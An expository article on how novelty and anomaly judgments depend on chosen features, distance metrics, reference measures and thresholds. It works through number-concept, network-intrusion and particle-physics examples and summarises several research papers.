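# How Novelty Judgments Depend on Feature Space, Metric and Reference Measure

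## The choices behind a judgment that something is novel

Novelty detection means finding new items that do not resemble the ones already known. Banks use it to catch card fraud, factories to detect machines that are starting to fail, and doctors to find unusual patients. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that differs considerably from some idea of what is normal. Some researchers distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. Among cats, for example, a dog would be an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare breed) an outlier, and a cat of a new breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues drop the distinction because essentially the same methods find all three, and the three words mean the same thing here.

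*Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, gives a small example with numbers. Someone has a number concept in mind and, when asked, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Nobody has asked about 7, 15, 23 or 21. Which of these four is novel?

Whether a number is novel relative to a set of odd primes from 3 to 19 depends on which of its features count. If size counts, a number might be novel when it lies outside that range. If oddness counts, an even number would be novel, and if primeness counts, a composite number would be. The number 7 is novel on none of these grounds, 15 only if primeness counts, 23 only if size counts, and 21 if either size or primeness counts.

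| | Between 3 and 19 | Odd | Prime | Leaves 3 or 5 on division by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 15 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 23 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 21 | no | yes | no | yes |

The last column is included because the four known members all pass that test too, leaving remainders of 3, 5, 5 and 3 when divided by 8. By this property 7, 15 and 23 are all novel, and 21, which had looked the most novel, is normal. Number theorists use this property, though it may seem contrived. An odd prime leaves a remainder of 3 or 5 when divided by 8 exactly when no square number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by that prime.

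Oddness, primeness and the remainder test all fit the seven answers equally well, because every number that got a "no" is even, so the answers don't determine which property to use. Size alone does not fit, since 4 and 14 got a "no" but lie between 3 and 19.

### The terms

A *representation*, or *feature space*, is the set of properties used to describe the items. Each property is an axis, and each item is a point. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) stress that the choice of description is arbitrary. For example, a computer can receive a photograph as pixel values, a JPEG file or encrypted data, but the photographed object is the same. A change of description that can be reversed without loss is a *reparametrization*. A simple example is converting a length from centimetres to inches.

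A *metric* is a rule that gives the distance between two items. The distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, and going by way of C must never be shorter than going direct (the triangle inequality). Even when size is the only property on record, there is more than one metric to choose from. Take each new number's distance to the nearest known member, first as a plain difference and then as a ratio. (Strictly, the logarithm of the ratio is the metric, but it puts the numbers in the same order.)

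| | Nearest member | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 13 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 21 | 19 | 2 | 1.11 |
| 23 | 19 | 4 | 1.21 |

If the numbers are compared by difference, 23 is the most novel and the others tie. Comparing them by ratio makes 7 the most novel, though it did not stand out by size, oddness or primeness.

A *kernel* gives the similarity of two items, often computed from their distance. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance and s is a width that the user sets. With s = 2, the similarity of 19 and 21 is 0.61 and that of 19 and 23 is 0.14, so 23 looks remote from 19. With s = 10, the similarities are 0.98 and 0.92, and 23 hardly stands out. A kernel doesn't have to use distance. For example, it can give two numbers a similarity of 1 if they leave the same remainder when divided by 8, and 0 otherwise. *Kernel methods in machine learning*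 treats a kernel as a similarity measure that comes with a feature map. Computing the kernel is equivalent to mapping the items into some space, perhaps one with very many dimensions, and taking their dot product there. Different kernels therefore correspond to different notions of similarity, as *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

*Density* is how concentrated the data are at a point, relative to a *reference measure*, which is a notion of volume or a background distribution. Of the four known members, 3 and 5 lie between 2 and 6, and 13 and 19 lie between 12 and 20. By ordinary length, the second interval is twice as long as the first, so the data are twice as dense in the first. If we instead measure an interval by the logarithm of the ratio of its endpoints, the first (a factor of 3) is more than twice as long as the second (a factor of 5/3), so the data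 are more than twice as dense in the second.

Rare points therefore need not have low density. Le Lan and Dinh showed this with an image of 15,625 pixels, each described by three colour values, in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels as the outliers. But the black shades fill a cube ten units on a side and the white ones a cube one unit on a side, so the white pixels are packed closely enough that their density equals that of the black. A detector that flags low-density points, even one given the exact distribution, misses the white pixels and flags one particular dark grey.

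The usual method takes as normal a *level set*, the region where the density exceeds a chosen *threshold*. Ruff and colleagues define it as the smallest region that holds, say, 95% of the probability. For the standard bell curve, that is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. As Le Lan and Dinh observe, infinitely many other regions also hold 95%. One of them excludes only the values from about −0.06 to 0.06, which would make the items closest to the mean the anomalies. Only the requirement that the region be the smallest rules this out, and that requires a measure of volume, commonly ordinary volume.

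Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define an item x as anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ, where h is the density of the data relative to a reference distribution μ, and ρ is a threshold. Since h changes whenever μ does, the choice of μ affects what counts as an anomaly as much as ρ does. They add that many popular algorithms assume a uniform μ without the user explicitly choosing it, which leaves the user only ρ to choose. In the search for new particles, what an outlier method treats as an anomaly also depends on the coordinate system, according to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026).

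Counting items instead of measuring volume removes only some of this dependence on representation. The probability of a whole region stays the same under any reparametrization, but someone still has to divide the items into regions. Le Lan and Dinh note that even with discrete data, such as text, two nearly equivalent inputs may count as one item or two depending on how the data is divided.

A *novelty score* assigns each item a number that ranks it on a scale from most normal to most novel. Examples are the distance to the nearest known member and the negative of the density. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as the logarithm if the scores are positive, does not change the ranking.

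Researchers mostly evaluate a score by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen anomaly above a randomly chosen normal item, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) gave this interpretation for medical diagnosis, where the pair is a diseased and a healthy subject.

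Computing an AUROC requires knowing which items are anomalies, and here that depends on the concept behind the numbers. If the concept is the odd numbers from 3 to 19, then 7 and 15 are normal and 21 and 23 are anomalies, which gives four pairs of an anomaly and a normal number to compare. Scored by difference, 23 ranks above both normal numbers and 21 ties with both, so the AUROC is 0.75. Scored by ratio, only one pair is ranked correctly (23 above 15), so the AUROC is 0.25, which is worse than guessing. If the concept is instead the primes from 3 upward, 23 is normal and 15 is an anomaly, and the AUROC for the difference score also falls to 0.25.

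### Three decisions

Every judgment so far has depended on three choices: which properties to record, how to measure distance or volume in them, and where to set the threshold for novelty. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) separates the first two in much the same way. Its method maps each item to a set of features, estimates the density of the normal items in that feature space, and scores a new item by how low the density is at its location.

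Whether something is judged novel can depend on which features are recorded. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. A detector that records the temperature without the place cannot tell the two cases apart, however well it measures and wherever it sets its threshold. In older methods a person chooses the features in advance, while deep learning methods try to learn them from the data.

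People seem to make this decision without instruction. In Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, which had only eight subjects, those who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 accepted the other powers of two and almost nothing else, but when they saw 16, 23, 19 and 20 they accepted numbers of about that size. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same kind of task to o1-mini, an OpenAI language model since superseded, and found that it relied on mathematical rules where people also used nearness in size.

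Unlike the other two decisions, drawing the line never changes the order of the items. With plain differences, a line at 3 makes 23 the only novel number, a line at 1 makes all four novel, and a line at 5 makes none novel, but 23 ranks first in every case. Where to put the line depends mostly on how much harm each kind of error would do. Ruff and colleagues recommend a tight normal region where missing an anomaly would do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, and a looser one where there would otherwise be too many false alarms for people to check.

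Recording and measuring are harder to separate. Recording the logarithm of each number and taking plain differences gives exactly the same distances as recording the number itself and taking logarithms of ratios. Giving a property zero weight in the metric has the same effect as not recording it. The division between the two is therefore partly a matter of convention, but it is useful because different people often make the two decisions at different times. In each of the ten cases that follow, the items stay the same while one decision changes.

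### Conservative concepts

A conservative concept is one drawn closely around its known examples without simply listing them. Arbital's version requires a simple boundary that also lets in as few instances as possible, so that an AI system asked for a burrito makes an ordinary, edible one, preferably by ordinary means. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers could fail to learn such a concept. The simplest concept that covers them may include absurdly tiny screwdrivers, while a concept limited to exactly those 10,000 objects would prevent the system from ever making another.

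Arbital offers four candidates for the number concept. "All odd numbers" is simple but has no upper limit. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes nine numbers, and "primes between 3 and 19" includes seven but is slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as tight as possible but not simple. The remainder test supplies a fifth candidate. Between 3 and 19, the numbers that leave 3 or 5 on division by 8 are 3, 5, 11, 13 and 19, only one more than the known members. This is tighter than the primes, and it excludes 7. Whether it is simple depends on who is judging, since a computer can check it with a single division, while most people would find "prime" more natural. Tenenbaum describes the rules his subjects preferred as, loosely, the most specific ones that cover the examples and also meet some criterion of psychological simplicity. That is very nearly Arbital's definition, except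 that it judges simplicity by human psychology.

What counts as "fewest" or "simple" depends on the counting method and the vocabulary, so the phrase "conservative concept" may not refer to anything until someone has decided what to record, how to measure it and where to stop. Taylor and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear what would count as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts are a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in the world and not only in our intuitions.

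## Network traffic: detecting anomalies by classifying against an artificial background

Network defenders usually have many records of ordinary traffic and few or no examples of the next attack. Steinwart and colleagues showed how to detect novelty under these conditions with an ordinary classifier. The user draws artificial points at random from a chosen reference distribution µ and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the real data. An item counts as anomalous if the classifier labels it artificial. Choosing a different µ can reverse the result for the same traffic.

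### From density to classification

Let Q be the distribution of the normal data, and h its density relative to µ. As before, an item x is anomalous when h(x) is at most the threshold ρ.

To turn this into a classification problem, give every real item the label +1 and every artificial item the label −1. Imagine a machine that produces labelled items one at a time. With probability s it draws an item from Q and labels it +1, and with probability 1 − s it draws one from µ and labels it −1. For any particular x, the two sources contribute in the proportion s·h(x) to 1 − s, so the probability that x carries the label +1 is

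P(+1|x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s).

The classifier that makes the fewest errors outputs +1 whenever this probability is above ½, which happens when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If s = 1/(1 + ρ), then (1 − s)/s = ρ, so the classifier outputs +1 exactly on the level set where h(x) > ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.7, so the classifier receives 700 artificial items for every 1,000 real ones, and a network carries four kinds of session (a session is one exchange between two computers). Web sessions make up 50% of the real traffic, email 30%, file transfers 15% and remote logins 5%. The table compares a uniform µ, which assigns 25% to each kind, with a web-heavy µ, which assigns them 80%, 10%, 8% and 2%, in that order.

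| | Real sessions | Artificial, uniform µ | h and verdict | Artificial, web-heavy µ | h and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 500 | 175 | 2.0, normal | 560 | 0.625, anomalous |
| Email | 300 | 175 | 1.2, normal | 70 | 3.0, normal |
| File transfer | 150 | 175 | 0.6, anomalous | 56 | 1.875, normal |
| Remote login | 50 | 175 | 0.2, anomalous | 14 | 2.5, normal |

The classifier labels a kind of session anomalous when artificial examples outnumber real ones. With the uniform µ, file transfers (150 real, 175 artificial) and remote logins (50 real, 175 artificial) are anomalous. With the web-heavy µ, only web sessions are anomalous (500 real, 560 artificial). The two sets of labels disagree about three of the four kinds, even though the real sessions, features and threshold are the same.

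Someone might pick the web-heavy µ, assuming that attackers hide in the busiest traffic. An alarm that goes off for half of all sessions would be useless, but it follows correctly from that choice of µ and ρ.

### Measuring success without any anomalies

Classification also solves a problem in measuring how well a detector works. Computing the AUROC requires examples of anomalies, which network operators may not have. The usual error for level sets is the probability, under µ, of the region where the detector's estimate differs from the true level set. Nobody can compute this *level-set error* because the true level set is unknown, and Steinwart and colleagues "strongly believe" that no method can estimate it from samples with guaranteed accuracy.

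The classification error, or *risk*, needs no such knowledge. It is

R = 1/(1 + ρ) × alarm rate + ρ/(1 + ρ) × volume.

The alarm rate is the share of real items that the detector calls anomalous, and the volume is the share of µ that it calls normal. Both can be estimated by counting, using a test set of real items and a sample of artificial ones. For the four kinds of session and the uniform µ, the best detector has an alarm rate of 0.20 and a volume of 0.50. On 1,000 real and 700 artificial items, it makes 200 + 350 = 550 errors, a risk of 0.32. No detector can have a lower risk here, because real and artificial sessions overlap, so a detector should be judged by how far its risk lies above this minimum.

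Steinwart and colleagues proved that the level-set errors of a sequence of detectors shrink to zero exactly when their risks fall to the minimum. However, two detectors with the same level-set error can have different risks. A detector that wrongly accepts file transfers makes 575 errors instead of 550, while one that wrongly accepts remote logins makes 675. Both have a level-set error of 0.25, since each kind of session accounts for a quarter of µ. Accepting file transfers adds fewer errors because their density of 0.6 is close to the threshold of 0.7.

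A classifier whose risk is near the minimum can therefore still have a large level-set error if µ gives high probability to items whose density is close to the threshold ρ. Suppose that, for small t, the µ-probability of items whose density is within t of ρ is at most C·t^q, where C and q are constants. Then the level-set error is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power q/(1 + q). A larger q means that fewer items are borderline and that a small excess risk gives a tighter bound on the level-set error.

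Statisticians had already been looking for level sets by maximising the *excess mass* of a region, which is its probability under Q minus ρ times its probability under µ. For any detector's normal region, this equals 1 − (1 + ρ)R, so maximising it is the same as training a classifier to minimise R. In the example, the excess mass is 0.80 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.45. According to the paper, nobody had noticed this connection before.

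### Which artificial negatives the proof covers

Adding artificial anomalies was already common in intrusion detection. The proof justifies this only when the artificial samples come from the same µ that defines the anomalies and the weights of the two classes match ρ. Steinwart and colleagues warn that other ways of sampling may perform badly.

With a different sampling plan, the classifier still learns a level set, but for another µ or ρ. Without the weights, for example, ρ is the number of artificial items per real one. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, mention an earlier method that generates 30 to 60 artificial items for each normal one. Without weights, ρ would then be between 30 and 60, and all four kinds of session would be anomalous under either µ. The same ρ could be sensible in data with many features, where normal items are concentrated in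 a tiny part of the space and h is very large.

In principle, any good classifier would work. The paper uses a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest margin in the feature space of its kernel. It proves that the SVM's risk converges to the minimum as the data grow, provided that the kernel is *universal* (able to approximate any continuous function, as the Gaussian kernel can) and that the penalty on complicated boundaries shrinks at a suitable rate. With enough data, all universal kernels therefore lead to the same region, which is determined by µ and ρ. The choice of kernel still affects how much data the detector needs.

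### Sixteen months of traffic from one computer

Steinwart and colleagues first tested the method on two artificial problems with ten features. The data were roughly Gaussian in one and a mixture of two roughly Gaussian distributions in the other. As expected, methods that fit Gaussians did best on these problems, and the new SVM was next best at most thresholds.

They then recorded the outgoing traffic of a working computer for 16 months and summarised each hour by 12 features, including the number of sessions, the average bytes and packets sent and received per session, the average session length, and the number of different addresses and ports contacted. This gave 11,664 hourly vectors, which they rescaled so that every feature ran from 0 to 1. They trained on 4,000 hours, used 2,000 to choose the detectors' settings, and tested on the remaining 5,664. They used the uniform distribution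 on the 12-dimensional unit cube as µ and drew 10,000 artificial hours from it for training, 100,000 for choosing settings, and another 100,000 for testing.

They compared four detectors at values of ρ from 0.005 to 50:

- their own SVM
- the one-class SVM, a standard method that uses no reference distribution
- a single Gaussian fitted to the data
- a mixture of several Gaussians

The new SVM and the mixture had almost the same risk, and both did much better than the other two at nearly every ρ. Plots of alarm rate against volume, where a smaller volume is better at the same alarm rate, gave the same ranking. The normal regions took up about a hundredth of the cube or less.

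The experiment included no intrusions, so its results measure how well each detector found the level set relative to a uniform background, not how many attackers it would have caught. The authors had wanted a µ that captured some notion of anomalous behaviour on a network, but only their own method could use one. They chose a uniform µ to make the comparison possible, because the Gaussian methods define density relative to a uniform measure. They add that this may have been unfair to the one-class SVM, which has no reference measure.

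Whether µ is uniform also depends on the choice of features. If the paper had used the logarithms of the byte counts, a uniform µ would have placed many more of its artificial hours at small byte counts. Converting µ along with the data gives the same h in any coordinates, as the section on particle collisions explains, but the converted µ is usually no longer uniform.

Two of the twelve features are the number of different addresses and the number of different ports, each divided by the number of sessions. All three counts are already on the list, so these quotients add no information. But a point drawn uniformly from the cube almost never satisfies the two divisions, so nearly every artificial hour describes traffic that could not exist. Given unlimited data, a perfect classifier could recognise real hours by checking the arithmetic and would never flag one as anomalous. The actual detectors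 avoided this because they drew far coarser boundaries, but dropping the two redundant features would still have changed what the uniform background meant.

### The hidden classification problem

People who monitor networks usually want to catch intrusions, which are real events whether or not anyone has labelled them. Steinwart and colleagues call this a *hidden classification problem*, in which every item has a true label but the user sees only the items. The choice of µ and ρ can therefore be wrong, whereas it couldn't be if µ and ρ simply defined "anomalous" as having low density relative to µ.

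The same method solves the hidden problem, but only if µ is the actual distribution of intrusions and ρ is twice their share of all traffic. If Q is the distribution of all traffic, intrusions included, then h(x) equals the share of intrusions divided by the probability that x is an intrusion. So h(x) is at most ρ exactly when that probability is at least one half. A user with no labels knows neither the distribution of intrusions nor their share, and has to guess both.

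The four kinds of session show how badly a guess can turn out. Suppose that 350 of the 1,000 real sessions are intrusions: 280 web sessions, 35 emails, 28 file transfers and 7 remote logins. (This share is unrealistically high, but it keeps ρ at 0.7.) The intrusions then have exactly the same distribution across the four kinds as the web-heavy µ.

| Detector | Kinds flagged | False alarms | Intrusions missed | Total errors |
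|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy µ | web | 220 | 70 | 290 |
| Uniform µ | file transfer, remote login | 165 | 315 | 480 |
| No alarms at all | none | 0 | 350 | 350 |

The detector with the uniform µ has found its own level set perfectly, and its risk in telling real from artificial sessions is as low as possible. Yet as an intrusion detector it does worse than one that never raises an alarm. The unavoidable loss from a wrong µ or ρ is called the *model error*, and more data cannot reduce it.

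The choice of µ also affects how researchers test detectors. A common method is to take a dataset with labelled classes, treat one class as normal, and count how many items from the other classes the detector flags. Steinwart and colleagues consider this problematic because the result depends both on how well the detector finds its level set and on how well its µ happens to suit that dataset. A good score on one dataset is then weak evidence of how well the detector will do on another.

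### µ as a prior on anomalies

Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, describe µ as a prior on the distribution of anomalies, and a uniform µ as assuming no knowledge of where they will appear. Their user chooses what share of normal data to keep, such as 90%, instead of choosing ρ. Ruff and colleagues specify a level set the same way. Choosing the share directly fixes the false alarm rate, which is often the number a user cares about.

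Uniform artificial data work poorly when there are many features, because normal items may occupy a very small part of the cube and most artificial points then land too far away to help locate the boundary. Davenport and colleagues tried two remedies. In *thinning*, they drew many more points than they needed and repeatedly discarded one of the closest pair, leaving the rest well spread out. In *manifold sampling*, they picked a normal item at random and drew a point from a sphere around it, with a radius equal to the average distance from an item to its tenth-nearest neighbour. They then thinned these points too. Otherwise the artificial points would be densest where the real data were densest, and the classifier would be comparing the data with a blurred copy of themselves.

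They tested these on five benchmark datasets, training on one class as normal and holding back the other as the real anomalies. They could then compare a detector's volume under the uniform µ with the share of real anomalies it missed. Their two-class SVM gave the following results on three medical datasets:

| Dataset | Artificial points drawn | Volume | Real anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
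| Heart | uniformly from the cube | 0.136 | 41% |
| Heart | near the data | 0.002 | 61% |
| Breast cancer | uniformly from the cube | 0.121 | 63% |
| Breast cancer | near the data | 0.007 | 77% |
| Thyroid | uniformly from the cube | 0.319 | 24% |
| Thyroid | near the data | 0.294 | 3% |

Sampling near the data always reduced the volume. On the thyroid data it also found many more of the real anomalies, but on the heart and breast cancer data it found fewer, although the volume had shrunk almost to nothing. This is the model error that Steinwart, Hush and Scovel had described the year before. Davenport and colleagues suspect that discrete features are the cause, since only the heart and breast cancer datasets include them and the distance-based sampling suits them badly.

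They also trained the same kind of SVM with access to real anomalies. On the heart data, it missed 23% of anomalies instead of 61%. The gap was much smaller on the thyroid data (both about 3%) and on an artificial dataset with 20 features (both about 1%). On the breast cancer data, real anomalies lowered the miss rate only from 77% to 69%, so neither detector was much use. They conclude that a uniform prior is often reasonable, because the miss rates were comparable on three of the five datasets. That is fair, but a detector's user can't tell in advance whether the data will be like the thyroid set or the heart set.

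### Do artificial anomalies need to resemble real ones?

Recent neural network studies keep the basic method but disagree about the purpose of the artificial anomalies. Zhou and colleagues extend the 2005 framework to neural networks and use it to detect network intrusions. Their artificial anomalies serve only as a contrast that helps the network learn the boundary of normal data, and they stress that these points are not meant to resemble any real attack. The network can then use the boundary to flag attacks of any kind.

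This is right about attacks that fall outside the boundary. But the boundary's location depends on µ, as the four kinds of session showed, so one cannot first learn a boundary of normal data without assuming anything about anomalies. A uniform µ is a weak assumption in that it puts artificial points in every region, but it does badly when attackers imitate common traffic.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows why a detector can fail when it uses examples of one known kind of attack as the negatives. Suppose a clinic's known sick patients all have high blood pressure, and a new patient arrives with very low pressure. Such a reading is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the known sick. If its density is 0.1 among the healthy and 0.001 among the known sick, the ratio is 100, and the detector confidently classifies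 the patient as normal.

Their remedy is to mix the known anomalies with uniform artificial ones. If the known anomalies have density h₋ and make up a share w of the mixture, the mixture has density w·h₋ + (1 − w), which never falls below 1 − w. With w = ½, the patient's ratio drops from 100 to 0.2, and the detector flags the low reading. The uniform anomalies also help training. Where normal data and known anomalies meet without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from +1 to −1, and a network that computes a continuous function cannot reproduce the jump. Adding uniform anomalies on both sides makes the change gradual.

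The mixture was tested on five datasets, including NSL-KDD, a standard benchmark of labelled network connections. The network trained on normal data and some known anomalies, and the tests mostly used kinds of anomaly it had never seen. Performance was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test. By this measure, the network did better with uniform noise than without it on 19 of 24 unseen kinds.

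| Unseen attack | Random guessing | Known anomalies only | With uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding a machine with requests) | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Probing (scanning for weaknesses) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without the noise, the network did worse than chance on both. One artificial connection for every thousand real ones gave most of the gain, and results for probing were clearly worse with twenty per real connection than with one. Detectors of other designs improved less consistently. DeepSAD, which starts by learning to compress and reconstruct its inputs, improved on only 9 of the 24 unseen kinds.

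Lau and colleagues report that their networks' scores were always high and usually perfect in validation, where the anomalies were known or artificial, but could be low on unseen real anomalies, particularly in a collection of harmful texts. They name attackers who deliberately evade detection as the extreme case of this problem. The feature space matters too, because the noise for images and text was noise in the numerical descriptions that pretrained networks compute, which is quite different from uniform noise among pixels or letters.

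Uniform noise also has a practical drawback. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls classification against it particularly ineffective in high dimensions, because filling the space would take a massive number of samples. Its experiments suggest that image detectors avoid this difficulty when their negatives are ordinary photographs. Photographs are a much more specific µ than noise, and using them assumes that anomalies will look like photographs of something.

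Other researchers want artificial anomalies to be as realistic as possible. *Synthesis4AD* (2026), which generates defects in three-dimensional objects, calls realism a prerequisite because unrealistic defects give the detector spurious cues. *Enhancing Tabular Anomaly Detection via Pseudo-Label-Guided Generation* (2026) recommends a compromise, in which artificial anomalies match the likely real ones but also spread some way towards the edge of the normal class. Both approaches assume that someone can tell what real anomalies look like before having many examples.

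*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) tested that assumption on small industrial transport containers. A classifier trained on good containers and artificial defects reached an AUROC of 0.70 on real defects. Adding 5% of the real defects to the training data raised it to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. On a standard set of textured surfaces, artificial defects alone did as well as a mixture with 10% real ones (0.995 against 0.994). To explain the difference, the researchers measured the direction in which defects move an item away from the normal ones in feature space. For one type of container, the directions for artificial and real defects were 73 degrees apart, and across the groups compared, a larger angle went with a lower AUROC. Measuring the angle requires real defects, so users who have none can't use it to check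 whether their artificial ones are good enough.

When only a handful of real anomalies are available, another option is to generate more like them. Raitoharju (2025), in *Generalized Reference Kernel With Negative Samples For Support Vector One-class Classification*, compared nine ways of choosing the reference points that shape a one-class SVM's kernel. The anomalies in this design change which normal items the detector treats as similar, rather than serving as a second class to separate from the normal data. Using only normal items as reference points gave very poor results. Points created by pushing outwards from the normal data, without using any anomalies, did better, but not as well as points based on real anomalies. The best method for small samples combined the real anomalies with random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread, which she admits must be a very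 coarse approximation in most cases.

Across 14 small tasks, her method clearly beat an ordinary two-class SVM when there were 5 or 10 real anomalies to learn from. With 30 or more, the ordinary SVM did better, without using any artificial data.

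## Particle collisions: the same events ranked in different coordinates

Physicists searching for unknown particles have no examples to learn from, whereas a network operator may eventually collect a few real attacks. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator near Geneva, detectors record the debris of colliding protons. Physicists describe each recorded collision, called an *event*, by numbers such as the energies, angles and masses of what came out. The Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, has so far accounted for what the searches found. A new particle would appear as events that the theory doesn't account for.

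### Why physicists look for rare events

Theorists have proposed too many new particles for anyone to search for them one at a time. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, sort the more general searches by what they assume about new events:

- New events are rare, so they fall where the density of ordinary events, p_B, is low.
- New events are overdense, so the ratio p_S/p_B is high somewhere, where p_S is the density of new events.
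- New events resemble particles that theorists have already described.

The assumption that new events fall where ordinary events are rare requires the least information. Almost all recorded events are ordinary, so an anomaly detector can learn p_B from the data and flag the events where it is lowest. Nobody has to describe the new particle first, and the method works about as well when new events are very scarce. It fails when new events fall in the middle of the ordinary ones, however many there are. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* illustrates this with a small bump on a smoothly falling curve. No event in the bump is odd by itself, but there are more of them than the smooth curve predicts.

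### How a change of coordinates changes density

Suppose an event has a single coordinate x with density p(x), and someone re-describes it by y = f(x), where f is smooth and reversible. A short interval of width dx around x contains a share p(x)·dx of the events. After the change, the same events lie in an interval of width |f′(x)|·dx, where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. If q is the density of y, the two shares must be equal:

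q(y)·|f′(x)|·dx = p(x)·dx, so q(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density therefore falls where f stretches the axis and rises where f squeezes it. With several coordinates, the *Jacobian determinant* replaces the slope. It is the factor by which f scales a small volume around the point.

If f(x) = ax + b, the slope is a everywhere, so the change divides every density by |a| and the ranking stays the same. Changing units has this form, and so does subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But a fixed density threshold can flag different events after a change of unit. Physicists give masses in GeV or TeV (1,000 GeV), and a density per TeV is 1,000 times the density per GeV. Kasieczka and colleagues avoid this problem by flagging a fixed share of events, such as the rarest 1%, which depends only on the ranking.

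A nonlinear f can also change the ranking, because its slope varies from point to point. In the table, x follows the standard normal distribution and the new coordinate is e^(−x).

| x | Density of x | Size of the slope | Density of e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 7.39 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 1.00 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.37 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.14 | 0.399 |

If x has a standard normal distribution, its density is the same at x = −2 and x = 2. In the coordinate e^(−x), the density at x = 2 equals the density at x = 0, the mean of x, while the density at x = −2 is about 55 times lower.

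### A test with two bell curves

Kasieczka and colleagues built an artificial search in which ordinary events come from the standard bell curve, N(0,1), and new events come from the same curve shifted one unit to the right, N(1,1). A low-density search in these coordinates flags both tails, but only the right tail is useful for finding new events.

They then re-described every event in two ways. The first used the bell curve's cumulative distribution function (CDF), which replaces each value with the share of ordinary events below it. This spreads the ordinary events evenly between 0 and 1, so none is rarer than any other. The second used tanh(x + 2), which squeezes high values together. It puts half of the ordinary events and 84% of the new ones between 0.964 and 1, so most of the new events lie where ordinary events are densest.

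The formulas give the AUROC of a perfect density detector in each case, and that of the ratio p_S/p_B for comparison:

| Coordinate | Low density | Ratio p_S/p_B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CDF of x | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| tanh(x + 2) | 0.25 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the density detector ranks a new event as more normal than an ordinary one three times out of four.

Kasieczka and colleagues trained three neural networks on a version in which every event had two such values. An *autoencoder* compresses each event to a single number and tries to rebuild it. The rebuilding error is the novelty score, because the network does best by using its limited capacity on common events. A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible map between the data and a simple distribution, and uses the change-of-variables formula to compute each event's density. The third network, a classifier, compared a reference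 sample of ordinary events with a target sample in which 10% of the events were new.

The autoencoder and the flow detected the new events reasonably well in the original coordinates. They could not find these events after the CDF map, and systematically discarded them after the tanh map. The classifier performed the same in all three coordinate systems.

### Jet masses and their logarithms

Kasieczka and colleagues call these maps contrived, so they repeated the comparison on simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public competition in anomaly detection. The ordinary events contain two *jets*, sprays of particles that start from a quark or gluon. In the new events, a particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV decays into two lighter ones with masses of 500 and 100 GeV, each of which produces a jet of roughly the same mass. The jet masses, m₁ and m₂, therefore help identify the new events.

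Because jet masses cover a wide range, physicists often take their logarithms before training a network. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of the logarithms is p(m₁, m₂)·m₁·m₂. Suppose ordinary events are five times as dense at masses of 100 and 50 GeV as at 500 and 100 GeV. The product m₁·m₂ is ten times larger for the heavier pair, so after taking logarithms, events are twice as dense at the heavier pair. Taking logarithms makes heavy pairs look more normal and light pairs more novel.

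Kasieczka and colleagues trained a normalizing flow only on ordinary events to estimate the density in each set of coordinates, then flagged the 1% of events with the lowest density in each. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events, although the underlying events and recorded masses were the same.

Changing the coordinates also changed how well the autoencoder and the flow found the new events, and it affected the autoencoder more. The classifier again performed the same in both coordinate systems. A similar but weaker effect appeared with a jet's *subjettiness*, which measures how closely the jet resembles one prong of particles or two. Some physicists record τ₁ and τ₂, the scores for one and two prongs, while others record τ₁ and the ratio τ₂/τ₁. Either pair can be computed from the other.

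### How far a re-description can go

Le Lan and Dinh had already studied, in general terms, how much an invertible map can change density-based novelty rankings. They assumed a perfect density model, so their results don't depend on a badly trained network.

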